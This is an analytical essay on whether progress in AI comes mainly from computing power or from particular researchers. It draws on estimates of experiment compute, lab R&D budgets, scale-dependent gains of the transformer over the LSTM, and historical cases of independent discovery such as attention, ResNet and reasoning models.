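In his 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever argued that proving an idea does not require the largest computers. Besides the transformer, he cited AlexNet, which he helped invent and which was trained on two GPUs. He also cited ResNet, a 2015 design that made much deeper image-recognition networks trainable, and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which he suggested did not need an especially large amount of compute. However, he thinks compute becomes a major advantage once every company is working within the same approach and trying to build the best system.

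If anything, his limit of 64 GPUs overstates what the transformer needed, because the group used a single machine with eight. Barnett puts that machine's capacity at 85 TFLOP/s, less than a tenth of one H100's. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed would need about 28 hours to repeat all the experiments Barnett counted. That would cost less than $100 at the rental prices Epoch AI assumes, $1.50 to $3 an hour.

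However, nobody in 2017 could have developed the transformer for the equivalent of $100, because nobody knew which experiments to run. Barnett's figures cover the experiments that appear in successful papers and leave out failed attempts and early exploration. The cost of the transformer group's unreported variants, for example, is unknown. If nine in ten ideas fail and each costs the same to test, the field spends ten times the published amount for every success.

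The figures also exclude the earlier research that each paper relied on. "Attention Is All You Need," for example, used byte-pair encoding to split up words, and the catalogue lists the experiments behind that method separately. A full total for the transformer would also include some of the compute used to develop attention, though there is no obvious place to stop counting.

Many ideas then need further tests at a larger scale before a company will depend on them. The catalogue contains one clear example, a training method called fill-in-the-middle, which teaches a model to supply a missing passage between two pieces of text. The experiments in the original 2022 paper took 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, and DeepSeek's check of the method two years later took more, 8.6 × 10²² FLOP. For most of the other innovations, the follow-up work is scattered across several papers that Barnett did not count.

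Because the catalogue relies on open models, it also misses whatever Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have discovered and kept secret, and these companies often work at the largest scales. It leaves out the later stages of training, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Developers also tend to cite their own work, so DeepSeek accounts for 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3. This probably makes Chinese research look more prominent than it is.

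Most of these omissions make the estimates too low as a measure of the compute researchers used, but they don't show that researchers needed that much. With less compute, they would have run smaller tests and abandoned weak ideas sooner, and might have looked for different ideas altogether. Barnett therefore calls his figures a lower bound on the compute used, but not on the compute required. This weakens the argument that new ideas require large experiments, since smaller ones might also have worked. It also weakens the argument that they require little compute, since the small experiments in famous papers may be only part of the search.

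Patel challenged Sutskever on budgets, saying that by public estimates OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than the $3 billion that Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised in total. Sutskever answered that his rivals also have to serve customers and develop product features, and that they divide their research compute among many projects. A company that pursues one direction can therefore have nearly as much compute for its main idea as a much richer one. That is a reasonable defence of a small company that already knows what it wants to test, but a weaker reply to Patel's point about a laboratory with fifty ideas to choose among.

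### What laboratories spend on experiments

Company accounts provide some evidence about the compute that published papers leave out. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending for 2024 from press reports about documents that the company had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, the latter being one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies $2 billion for research compute and a total of $5 billion for research and development. Part of that total was a forecast, because the documents dated from September 2024. Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs, which produced the models OpenAI released, from details such as the likely number of chips and the length of each run.

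In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final training runs | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $109 million |
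| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $189 million |

The remainder is an upper limit on experiment compute, because it also covers unreleased models and the production of synthetic training data. The amounts are also measured in money, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a long training run, so experiments probably made up a smaller share of operations than of spending. MiniMax's percentage is especially uncertain because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from a single video model, which might have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train.

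Budgets have grown since then, but the newer figures are less detailed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts about half of OpenAI's 2025 compute into research and development, with the rest serving users. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, so half of the 2025 budget would be about $8 billion. The true amount spent on research and development compute may be higher. TechSpot reported from OpenAI's financial results that $10.59 billion of its research and development spending that year went to Microsoft, which rents computing power to OpenAI.

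The most recent evidence comes from Anthropic's prospectus for its planned share sale. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models, about five times as much as a year earlier. The filing does not separate experiments from final training runs. If final runs took the same share as at the other three companies, between 10% and 23%, about $5 billion would remain for everything else.

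Companies spend this money on experiments rather than on larger final training runs, which suggests they expect experiments to improve their next models at least as much. It isn't clear from their accounts what kind of idea the experiments produce. A laboratory can spend billions on choosing training data and adjusting existing designs without looking for a replacement for the transformer, and a few thousand small experiments on new architectures would add little to the total.

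Companies that lag behind should need fewer experiments, because they can copy what has already worked elsewhere. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found that MiniMax does put a larger share of its budget into final runs than OpenAI, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds generally.

Repeating the transformer experiments costs $100, while a research budget can run to billions, partly because researchers don't know the answer in advance and partly because ideas that depend on scale need larger trials.

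## Why the transformer's advantage grows with computing power

By Barnett's count, finding the transformer took little compute. Developers have since saved far more compute by using it than the published experiments took, and they save a larger factor on larger training runs. This happens when an innovation benefits more from extra compute than the method it replaces.

### How a steeper curve becomes a growing gain

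When researchers train one kind of network at many sizes, its reducible loss (the loss above the error that no model can remove) usually follows a power law, falling by a constant percentage every time compute doubles. Under this power law, an LSTM trained with compute C has a reducible loss of A·C^(−a), and a transformer trained with compute T has a reducible loss of B·T^(−b). Researchers estimate the constants A, B, a and b from experiments. A larger a or b means the loss falls faster as compute grows.

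To find the compute-equivalent gain, set the two losses equal and solve for T:

A·C^(−a) = B·T^(−b)

T = (B/A)^(1/b) · C^(a/b)

The gain is the LSTM's compute divided by the transformer's:

C/T = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, the last exponent is zero and the transformer reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. If b is larger than a, that factor grows with compute. For example, if a/b is 0.8, the factor grows as C^0.2, so a 100,000-fold rise in compute multiplies it by 10. The same transformer design that needed a fifth of the LSTM's compute in a small experiment would then need only a fiftieth in a run 100,000 times larger.

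Gundlach and colleagues measured these exponents on web text and found 0.067 for an LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer. At these values, a hundredfold increase in compute removes 27% of the LSTM's reducible loss and 35% of the transformer's. The ratio a/b is about 0.72, so a 100,000-fold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 25. A transformer built much like the original had an exponent of 0.089, so most of the increase in the exponent came from replacing the LSTM and little came from later refinements.

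The formula also implies that the LSTM outperforms the transformer if compute is low enough. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, but that number is not very reliable because it is well below the compute used for the smallest models they trained. In 2021, Droppo and Elibol found a similar pattern in speech models, where LSTMs were more efficient at small sizes but transformers improved faster as they grew.

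It is unclear why the transformer's curve is steeper. Parallel training can't be the reason, because it saves time and the gain is measured in operations. Transformers may handle long texts better than recurrent networks do, but that can't explain the result from Gundlach and colleagues, who used sequences of only 128 tokens. Changes of design don't usually affect the slope. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues found no difference in slope between the LSTM and another recurrent network, and in 2022, Bansal and colleagues found little difference among several translation networks, including a hybrid of LSTM and transformer. Those two studies varied the amount of data rather than total compute, but they are a reason to ask for good evidence before accepting that the transformer is an exception.

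### Reconstructing a 22,000-fold gain

In a reconstruction first published in November 2025 and since revised, Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablations on a 3.6-million-parameter transformer, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

Most components made little difference. A newer function inside the artificial neurons made training 1.17 times as efficient, and a newer way of marking word positions made it 1.44 times as efficient. Different schedules for adjusting the size of the training steps changed the result by less than 5%. When the group replaced four components at once to recreate an early transformer, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient, compared with the 3.55 expected from the separate results. Even the whole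 step from an LSTM to a modern transformer improved efficiency less than tenfold at this size.

Published estimates for innovations the experiments didn't cover explain only a little more. These estimates are a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying them by the measured 7.9 gives about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

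The group then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, and the gap between them widened. A transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. To reach a lower loss, it needed 29 times as much as the transformer. Extrapolating to the compute developers used in 2017 gives a factor of about 77, and to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, a factor of 352.

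They found one other innovation whose gain grows strongly with scale, a change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any additional compute on a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should increase parameters and data at roughly the same rate, which meant training smaller models on much more text. They demonstrated their method with a model called Chinchilla.

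Gundlach and colleagues calculated the value of this rebalancing from Chinchilla's published loss formula rather than testing it themselves. Their equation gives a gain of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a gain of 2 to 4 for the largest models of their time.

The reconstruction for 2023 multiplies these gains:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a log scale |
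|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes treated as equally useful at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

The transformer and the rebalancing together account for 88%. A log scale is appropriate because the gains multiply, so each factor of 10 counts equally wherever it comes from.

Even the remaining 12% may depend on scale. Most of it comes from the 2-fold gain for mixture of experts. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found larger gains for this technique, 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

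The figure of 22,000 is about 6.5 times the total of 3,360. The true discrepancy may be larger, because Ho and colleagues extrapolated the 22,000 figure from 2014 to 2023, while Gundlach and colleagues treat it as the gain since 2012. If the compute requirement halved every eight months for the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, the gain would be roughly 90,000-fold.

The reconstruction implies much slower progress for small models. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, better algorithms may have improved training efficiency only 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law if chips double in efficiency every two years. A university group that trains small models has therefore gained much less from the same published ideas than a company that trains large ones.

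Scale-dependence also makes the measured speed of progress depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a developer trained the same mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year and never improved the design, its efficiency would appear to rise by 63% a year relative to an LSTM. It would not rise at all relative to an ordinary transformer, assuming that mixture of experts improves efficiency by a constant factor of 2. The choice of performance target can matter as much as the baseline. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* showed that estimates of the pace of progress in image recognition can differ about tenfold depending on whether the target is easy or hard to reach.

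### Why published estimates of the transformer's gain disagree

| Source | Comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, March 2024 | Statistical fit to published models | 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7) |
| Ho and colleagues, conference version | Same method, revised analysis | 9.6 (4.3 to 34.5) |
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | A 2014 translation network | 61 |
| Sanderson and colleagues, 2025 | Facebook's combined translation networks | 20 to 50 |
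| Gundlach and colleagues, measured | LSTM to modern transformer, small models | 7.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | LSTM to early transformer at 2023 compute | 352 |

Ho and colleagues' paper has two versions, which explains some of the confusion about their result. The transformer accounts for about 20% of all algorithmic progress on a log scale in the first version, and 23% in the version they presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year, although that version's conclusion still contains the old range of 3 to 46. The two ranges in the table aren't directly comparable because the first is a 95% interval and the second is a 90% interval.

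Gundlach and colleagues attribute a figure of about 60 to Ho and colleagues. It probably comes from an example that both versions quote, Hernandez and Brown's finding that a transformer matched a 2014 network on English-to-French translation with 61 times less compute. That finding compares two particular systems three years apart, and Ho and colleagues never present it as their own estimate.

A larger disagreement comes from the method. In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted, a transformer's reducible loss is about 5% lower than an older network's at every size. This lowers the curve without making it steeper, so the gain can hardly change with scale. It rises only from 8.4 at 10²² FLOP to 9.6 at 10²⁵. They also tried formulas whose slopes change over time, and these fitted the data almost as well. Their data therefore can't show whether the transformer's advantage grows with scale,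 and their low estimate is weak evidence that it doesn't.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) takes its estimate of 20 to 50 from the results table in the 2017 transformer paper. The lower figure compares the smaller transformer with Facebook's combined networks on German, which Sanderson and colleagues mislabel as French. The upper figure compares the larger transformer with Facebook's combined networks on French. Running several networks together uses much more computing power for a slightly better score, so both figures overstate the transformer's advantage. Both also compare the transformer with convolutional networks, whereas Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM.

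Sanderson and colleagues divide innovations into "compute-dependent" ones, which pay off mainly at scale, and "compute-independent" ones, which help at any size. To test this, they trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Multi-query attention, which shares keys and values between attention heads, had a gain of 0.67 in the smaller model, meaning it wasted compute, and 0.93 in the larger one. The gain from sparse attention, which compares each word with only some of the others, rose from 0.52 to 0.96.

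These results fit the idea of scale-dependence, but they are fragile. In the larger model, both techniques reached a lower loss than the standard design, which by the group's definition should give a gain of at least 1. Three of the supposedly compute-independent changes combined had a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger one. The experiment used only two model sizes and a fixed number of training steps, so it can't show whether that decline would continue. It does suggest that small trials can make an idea look better than it is as well as worse. The group tested neither the LSTM nor mixture of experts, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about the transformer's gain.

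### How far to trust the extrapolation

Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer had about 29 million parameters. They trained it on 40 tokens per parameter, which took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Their estimate for 2023 is for training runs about 65,000 times larger, and nobody has trained an LSTM at close to the scale needed to check it. If the LSTM's curve became steeper or flatter between those scales, the factor of 352 would be wrong.

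Small errors in the slopes also greatly change the estimated total gain. When the group varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper estimated it at 6,930, about twice the current figure. The transformer and the rebalancing still made up most of the gain in all these variations, so that conclusion is more reliable than the estimate of the total.

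The LSTM may also have performed below its potential. Gundlach and colleagues used a single layer and found that two-layer versions did worse at every size they tried, but very large LSTMs might still benefit from more layers. LSTM training also passed error information back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could draw on all 128. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have had little reason to do the same for LSTMs, so some of the measured difference may reflect that effort. The group acknowledges that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slopes.

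Gundlach and colleagues did not test changes in training data either. They allowed a factor of 3 for these changes, based on comparisons between older public datasets. The developers of one newer dataset claim a tenfold gain, and Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han argued in September 2026 that most progress in pretraining comes from data. If they are right, the transformer's share of the total is smaller than 72%, even if its own gain is as large as Gundlach and colleagues estimate.

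The figure of 22,000 is also uncertain. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that laboratories decide how much data and compute to use partly based on how well their methods work in small experiments. Ho and colleagues could not observe the quality of those methods, so their estimates can wrongly attribute its effect to data or compute. If laboratories with better methods also use more data, the fit overestimates the effect of data and underestimates the rate of progress. If they use less data because their methods need less, the errors are reversed.

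Whitfill suspects the second error. In experiments that keep the method fixed, the exponent for data is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Since the estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, a first guess is that the fit overstates the yearly rate about ninefold. Whitfill warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. One is that Ho and colleagues' preferred fit has no term for the loss that no model can remove. Without that term, the curve has to be flatter to match the data, which lowers the exponent. However, Ho and colleagues report that adding the term hardly changes their estimate of the yearly rate.

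Because the yearly rate compounds, a ninefold correction to it would reduce the nine-year total from 22,000 to about 3. That is probably too low, since Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9 with very small models. But even a much milder correction would bring the total below 3,360. The rough agreement between 22,000 and 3,360 is therefore poor evidence that the reconstruction is right. The best support for scale-dependence is the widening gap that Gundlach and colleagues measured directly.

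### Who deserves credit for the gain

If these estimates are roughly right, the transformer's gain over the LSTM rose from about 77 in 2017 to about 352 in 2023. This increase, a factor of 4.6, depended on both the inventors' design and the companies that paid for much larger training runs. The gain would have stayed near 77 without those runs, but the same money would have bought less improvement without the transformer. Some of the credit for the transformer's measured value therefore belongs to the companies that supplied the compute, and dividing credit for the increase between them and the inventors requires an assumption about what is fair.

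Ho and colleagues use one such assumption, the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the causes of an improvement in every possible order and averages each one's contribution. When there are two causes, each gets half of any benefit that requires both. On this basis, they attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models to greater scale and 5% to 40% to better algorithms. Because their formula mostly leaves out scale-dependence, it probably misses some of the benefit that required both.

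Forethought asks more directly what algorithms would have achieved if compute had stopped growing. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, it puts the gain between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400-fold with the compute that developers actually used and 155-fold with a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer, so the switch from the LSTM would have been a large advance even with no growth in compute.

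Growing compute budgets made the transformer more valuable after 2017, but they don't fully explain its discovery, because its inventors had already found an advantage large enough to show on a single machine. Forethought argues that later researchers would have needed less skill to notice this advantage, because even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM in 2026, perhaps by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000. If so, the transformer could not have stayed undiscovered for long while compute kept growing, provided someone tried the idea.

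The benefit of rebalancing model size and data was much harder to demonstrate with little compute. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the old and new recipes perform almost equally well, so a group limited to runs of that size would have had to infer the new recipe's advantage from the slopes of its curves. By Barnett's estimates, the DeepMind group's experiments took nearly 3,000 times as much compute as those in the transformer paper.

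## Whether particular people were needed

### Scientists compared with buildings

Good researchers tend to work where the equipment is good, so it is hard to tell which of the two makes a laboratory productive. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) studies a period when outside events took away one without the other. From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities, and later from Austrian ones. About 15% of the scientists lost their posts, including Albert Einstein and Max Born. Years later, Allied bombs destroyed the buildings of some universities and left others intact. Neither the government nor the bombers chose departments by their scientific promise, so the later differences between departments are probably due to these losses.

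Waldinger compared departments that had lost scientists with those that had not, and bombed departments with those that had not been bombed. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations (one standard deviation is the typical spread in output), while losing 10% of its buildings lowered it by about 0.05. Bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but those that had lost scientists were still less productive almost 50 years after the dismissals. Losing star scientists did much more damage than losing average ones, because stars help a department recruit other successful scientists.

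Waldinger warns that research has since come to rely much more on expensive equipment, such as particle accelerators, so his result may not hold today. AI is a good example of this change, since training a large network requires chips, whereas a physicist in 1944 could do some of his work without a laboratory.

He also measured the output of departments, not the progress of science. Many scientists who left Germany continued their research elsewhere. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) found that American patenting rose by 31% in the fields of the chemists who had fled. The dismissals are therefore strong evidence that a university depends on its people, but much weaker evidence that a discovery depends on a particular person.

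### What AI researchers say they lack

In 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, asked AI researchers in the United States what limited their work. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports 410 complete and 123 partial responses. The center drew its sample from a list of about 31,000 conference and journal authors and industry employees. Two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked at universities.

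Respondents rated how important various factors were to the success of their most significant recent project. Ninety percent called "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. When asked what they would spend money on first if their budget doubled, 52% chose hiring researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth chose compute. Respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected a project because of compute.

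The 90% figure is less informative than it looks, because almost every research project needs skilled people and researchers have an obvious reason to credit their own skill. The budget question is better evidence because it made people choose, but someone who wants to hire two programmers doesn't necessarily lack brilliant ideas.

The same people answered differently about the field as a whole. Fifty-nine percent strongly agreed that more compute had driven the past decade's progress, while only 32% strongly agreed that more researchers had, and 31% that better algorithms had. Both sets of answers can be right, because faster chips became available to everyone and so could drive the whole field forward while each group still struggled to find good people. For the following decade, 53% strongly agreed that better algorithms would drive progress and 40% that compute would.

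The survey closed a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The respondents who used the most compute were the most worried about getting enough of it, and the companies that now train the largest models are probably more like those respondents than like the average one. CSET concluded that governments can't treat compute as an all-purpose tool for promoting AI, which is a weaker claim than saying that compute matters little.

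Evidence from the last two years is thin. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews about whether AI systems could take over AI research. Possible limits came up in sixteen transcripts, with compute in eleven and data in five. Many participants thought that current systems lacked creativity, which some of them discussed as research taste. Two disagreed, arguing that an AI system can easily generate ideas and that the hard part is telling the good ones from the bad. These answers don't show that opinion has moved from talent to compute since 2022, because the interviewers asked what would limit AI systems, which can be copied, unlike the people a research group has to recruit.

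### What companies pay for researchers

Companies have recently paid very large sums for individual researchers. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. That summer the New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had accepted about $250 million over four years from Meta after turning down roughly half as much. A year earlier, Google had agreed to pay about $2.7 billion in a deal with Character.AI, a start-up Noam Shazeer had co-founded. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google's main reason was to get Shazeer back.

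These offers show that some executives believe a few people are worth far more than their colleagues. The offers would be rational even if compute were the main source of progress. A laboratory that spends $8 billion a year on research compute, about what OpenAI seems to have spent in 2025, would recover $62.5 million a year if one researcher's judgement made that compute about 0.8% more productive. A laboratory that spent more on compute could justify paying that researcher more.

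A company may also hire a researcher for reasons other than their ability to make discoveries. A recruit from a rival knows which experiments failed there, and the rival loses a good employee. Famous researchers attract others, as they did in the departments Waldinger studied. Companies that bid against one another can also pay too much.

Such prices also reflect past success. Hiring Shazeer was expensive in 2024 partly because the transformer had succeeded, and nobody in 2016 could have known which eight people at Google were about to invent it. If employers can identify the right people only after a breakthrough, high salaries are weak evidence that hiring them produces the next one.

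### How often two groups find the same thing

If a discovery depends on one person, nobody else should find it at about the same time. In "Are Inventions Inevitable?" (1922), Ogburn and Thomas listed discoveries that more than one person had made independently, to suggest that inventions are inevitable. The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961). He proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that only one person is known to have made. A scientist who learns that someone else has solved a problem usually stops working on it, so publication prevents the independent discoveries that would have followed.

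Discoveries that stay secret avoid this difficulty. Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English physicist, left much of his work on electricity unpublished, and *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts how other people later made the same discoveries. The delays varied widely. Cavendish established in the early 1770s that the force between electric charges falls with the square of the distance, and Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the same law in 1785. In 1781 Cavendish also found what is now called Ohm's law, which Georg Ohm did not publish until 1827. Better equipment had made that discovery much easier by then. Ohm had a steady source of current and an instrument to measure it, while Cavendish had judged the strength of a current by the shock it gave him.

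Merton's hypothesis is hard to refute. If two people independently make the same discovery, that supports it, and if only one does, a defender can say that the others gave up. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014), which discusses the subject sceptically, quotes Merton himself calling the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible".

Clancy looked for studies that count ordinary research too, because lists of famous coincidences can't show how common coincidences are. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 63% said someone had beaten them to a result at least once, but their answers imply that the risk of being beaten on any one project was only about 2.5%. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit their results in a shared database before publication, which makes duplicated work easy to see. About 2.9% of proteins there had more than one independent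 discoverer.

These rates give a rough idea of how long the world would wait for a replacement. If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea is p each year, the chance that nobody has done so after t years is (1 − p)^t. With p at 2% to 3%, there is a 54% to 67% chance that the idea is still missing after twenty years. Clancy also tries p = 10% for an important idea, which lowers that chance to 12%, but the wait would still be more than six years in half of all cases.

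Clancy's 10% is an illustration, but there is good evidence that important problems attract more competitors. In the protein database, the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that several people are likely to discover an idea if they can see beforehand that it will matter. If its importance becomes clear only later, few people will be looking for it, and it could stay undiscovered for decades.

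Shared reading probably explains some of the overlap, because scientists' work becomes less similar when they lose contact with one another. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and scientists on the two sides worked on less similar subjects each year. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed some fields so differently that a Soviet colleague was able to help Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, with a problem he had failed to solve for 20 years.

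Li and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion, that breakthroughs are inevitable "under the right intellectual conditions". In their sample of 12,564 influential articles, most earlier works had few successors that displaced them, but a few had many, far more than Merton's statistical model predicted.

Their data exclude conference papers, and machine-learning researchers publish most of their important work at conferences, so the transformer paper isn't in the sample. Independence is also hard to establish, as one of their examples shows. They count Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 article on DNA as proposing the double helix independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, even though Watson and Crick had used Franklin's measurements.

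### Three groups and one idea in 2014

Attention is one of the best-documented cases of independent discovery in AI. In early 2014, neural translation systems compressed a whole source sentence into one vector, and a second network wrote the translation from that vector. Long sentences lost much of their meaning in the process. In an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in December 2024, Dzmitry Bahdanau described how he dealt with this problem as an intern in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal.

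Bahdanau first thought of two cursors, one moving through the source sentence and one through the translation. His colleague Kyunghyun Cho recognised this as equivalent to an earlier model by Alex Graves. The design was also too hard to build in the five weeks left in Bahdanau's internship, so he tried moving both cursors forward at the same speed, which worked to some extent. He then remembered translation exercises at school, in which his eyes had moved back and forth between the two texts, and let the network learn where to look. This mechanism, attention, worked on the first try.

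*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, which Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio put online on 1 September 2014, used attention to raise the score on an English-to-French test from 17.8 to 26.8. In October, Jason Weston and his colleagues at Facebook described a similar mechanism in "memory networks", which look up stored facts to answer questions. Graves and his colleagues at DeepMind described another that month in the "neural Turing machine", a network that reads from and writes to an external memory. Six weeks is too short for either group to have started after reading Bahdanau's paper. Bahdanau called Graves's mechanism exactly the same idea, although Graves had wanted to give networks a memory like a computer's and Bahdanau had wanted to fix a translation system.

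The three groups did share some sources. In 2013, Graves had published a network that produced handwriting by sliding a soft window along a text, and Bahdanau thinks he may have read that paper. Still, if Bahdanau had chosen a different internship, the field would probably have had attention within a few months. He calls it a "nearly obvious idea" that someone would have found even without him and Graves. He credits Bengio's ambition, Cho's management of the project and his own programming skill, but his account suggests that these affected who found it first more than whether anyone found it.

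### Self-attention before the transformer

The next step took longer. In January 2016, Cheng, Dong and Lapata at the University of Edinburgh published an LSTM in which each word could attend to earlier words in the same text. In June, Parikh, Uszkoreit and two Google colleagues published the decomposable attention model, which judged whether one sentence follows from another and used no recurrence. With about 380,000 parameters, it matched the 86.3% accuracy of the Edinburgh network, which had 3.4 million. Adding self-attention raised its accuracy to 86.8%. In spring 2017, a group from IBM and Montreal used self-attention to summarise a sentence in a set of vectors, and researchers at Salesforce used it to write summaries of news articles.

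At least four groups had therefore used self-attention before the transformer paper appeared. Only Google's group had removed recurrence, in a model that chose labels rather than generating text. The remaining step was to build a whole translation system with self-attention and no recurrence. No other group is known to have done this independently, and none had a reason to once the paper was online.

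Bahdanau was as well placed as anyone to invent the transformer, yet he wrote that he had lacked the foresight to see attention as the basic operation of a network. When he read the 2017 paper, he told his colleagues that recurrent networks were dead. So an expert could see the idea's value immediately without having thought of it in the previous three years.

Some experts doubted the proposal even after hearing it. Steven Levy reported in Wired in 2024 that the sceptics included Jakob Uszkoreit's father, Hans, a well-known computational linguist. Jakob told Levy that mechanisms like self-attention often need careful work by a few very experienced people before they show any promise. If he is right, particular people mattered more for getting the proposal to work well enough to convince anyone than for coming up with it, since there were several similar proposals.

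In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber described an even earlier relative, "fast weight programmers", in which one network continually rewrites the weights of another. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber showed in 2021 that this method is mathematically equivalent to a simplified form of self-attention without the softmax. The idea had little influence for decades, perhaps partly because computers in the 1990s were far too slow to show what it could do. That would support the compute explanation better than the talent explanation.

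### Residual networks and reasoning models

Two more recent advances also had near-simultaneous discoverers, but in both cases the later group had learned something from the earlier one.

By 2015, researchers knew that adding layers to a network often helped up to a point and then made it worse. He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft found that a 56-layer network had a higher error than a 20-layer one even on its own training images, so the deeper network was failing to learn, not memorising too much. Their solution, the residual network or ResNet, adds each block's input x to its output F(x):

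y = F(x) + x

If a block isn't useful, training can push F(x) close to zero, and the block then passes its input on almost unchanged. Extra layers therefore do less harm. The ResNet published in December 2015 had 152 layers, and a combination of such networks won that year's ImageNet competition with an error rate of 3.57%.

Seven months earlier, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber in Switzerland had published highway networks, which use the formula

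y = H(x)·T(x) + x·C(x)

Here H(x) is the block's ordinary output, and T and C are learned gates that control how much of the output and the input, respectively, to let through. Setting both gates to 1 gives the ResNet formula. In practice, the group set C to 1 − T, so letting more of the output through meant letting less of the input through. He, Zhang and colleagues cited highway networks, but they removed the gates and showed much better results in very deep networks. The transformer adds each layer's input to its output in the same way.

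The later group had read the earlier paper, so this case can't show that both would have reached the idea alone. Highway networks also borrowed from the LSTM, which carries its memory forward by addition. But the two groups were working on the same obstacle in different countries, and one published a solution before the other. If either group had been missing, a usable method for training very deep networks would probably have arrived within a year or two.

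Reasoning models followed a similar pattern. OpenAI presented o1 in September 2024 and published charts in which its accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, but kept the method secret. In January 2025 two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, published their own reasoning models within days of each other and described how they had trained them.

DeepSeek's simplest version, R1-Zero, shows how simple the method can be. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the steps in better-than-average solutions more likely and those in worse ones less likely. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, this raised the share of problems solved on a single attempt from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek also tried searching through a tree of possible steps and training a second model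 to grade each step, but abandoned both. Moonshot AI reported that it didn't use these methods either.

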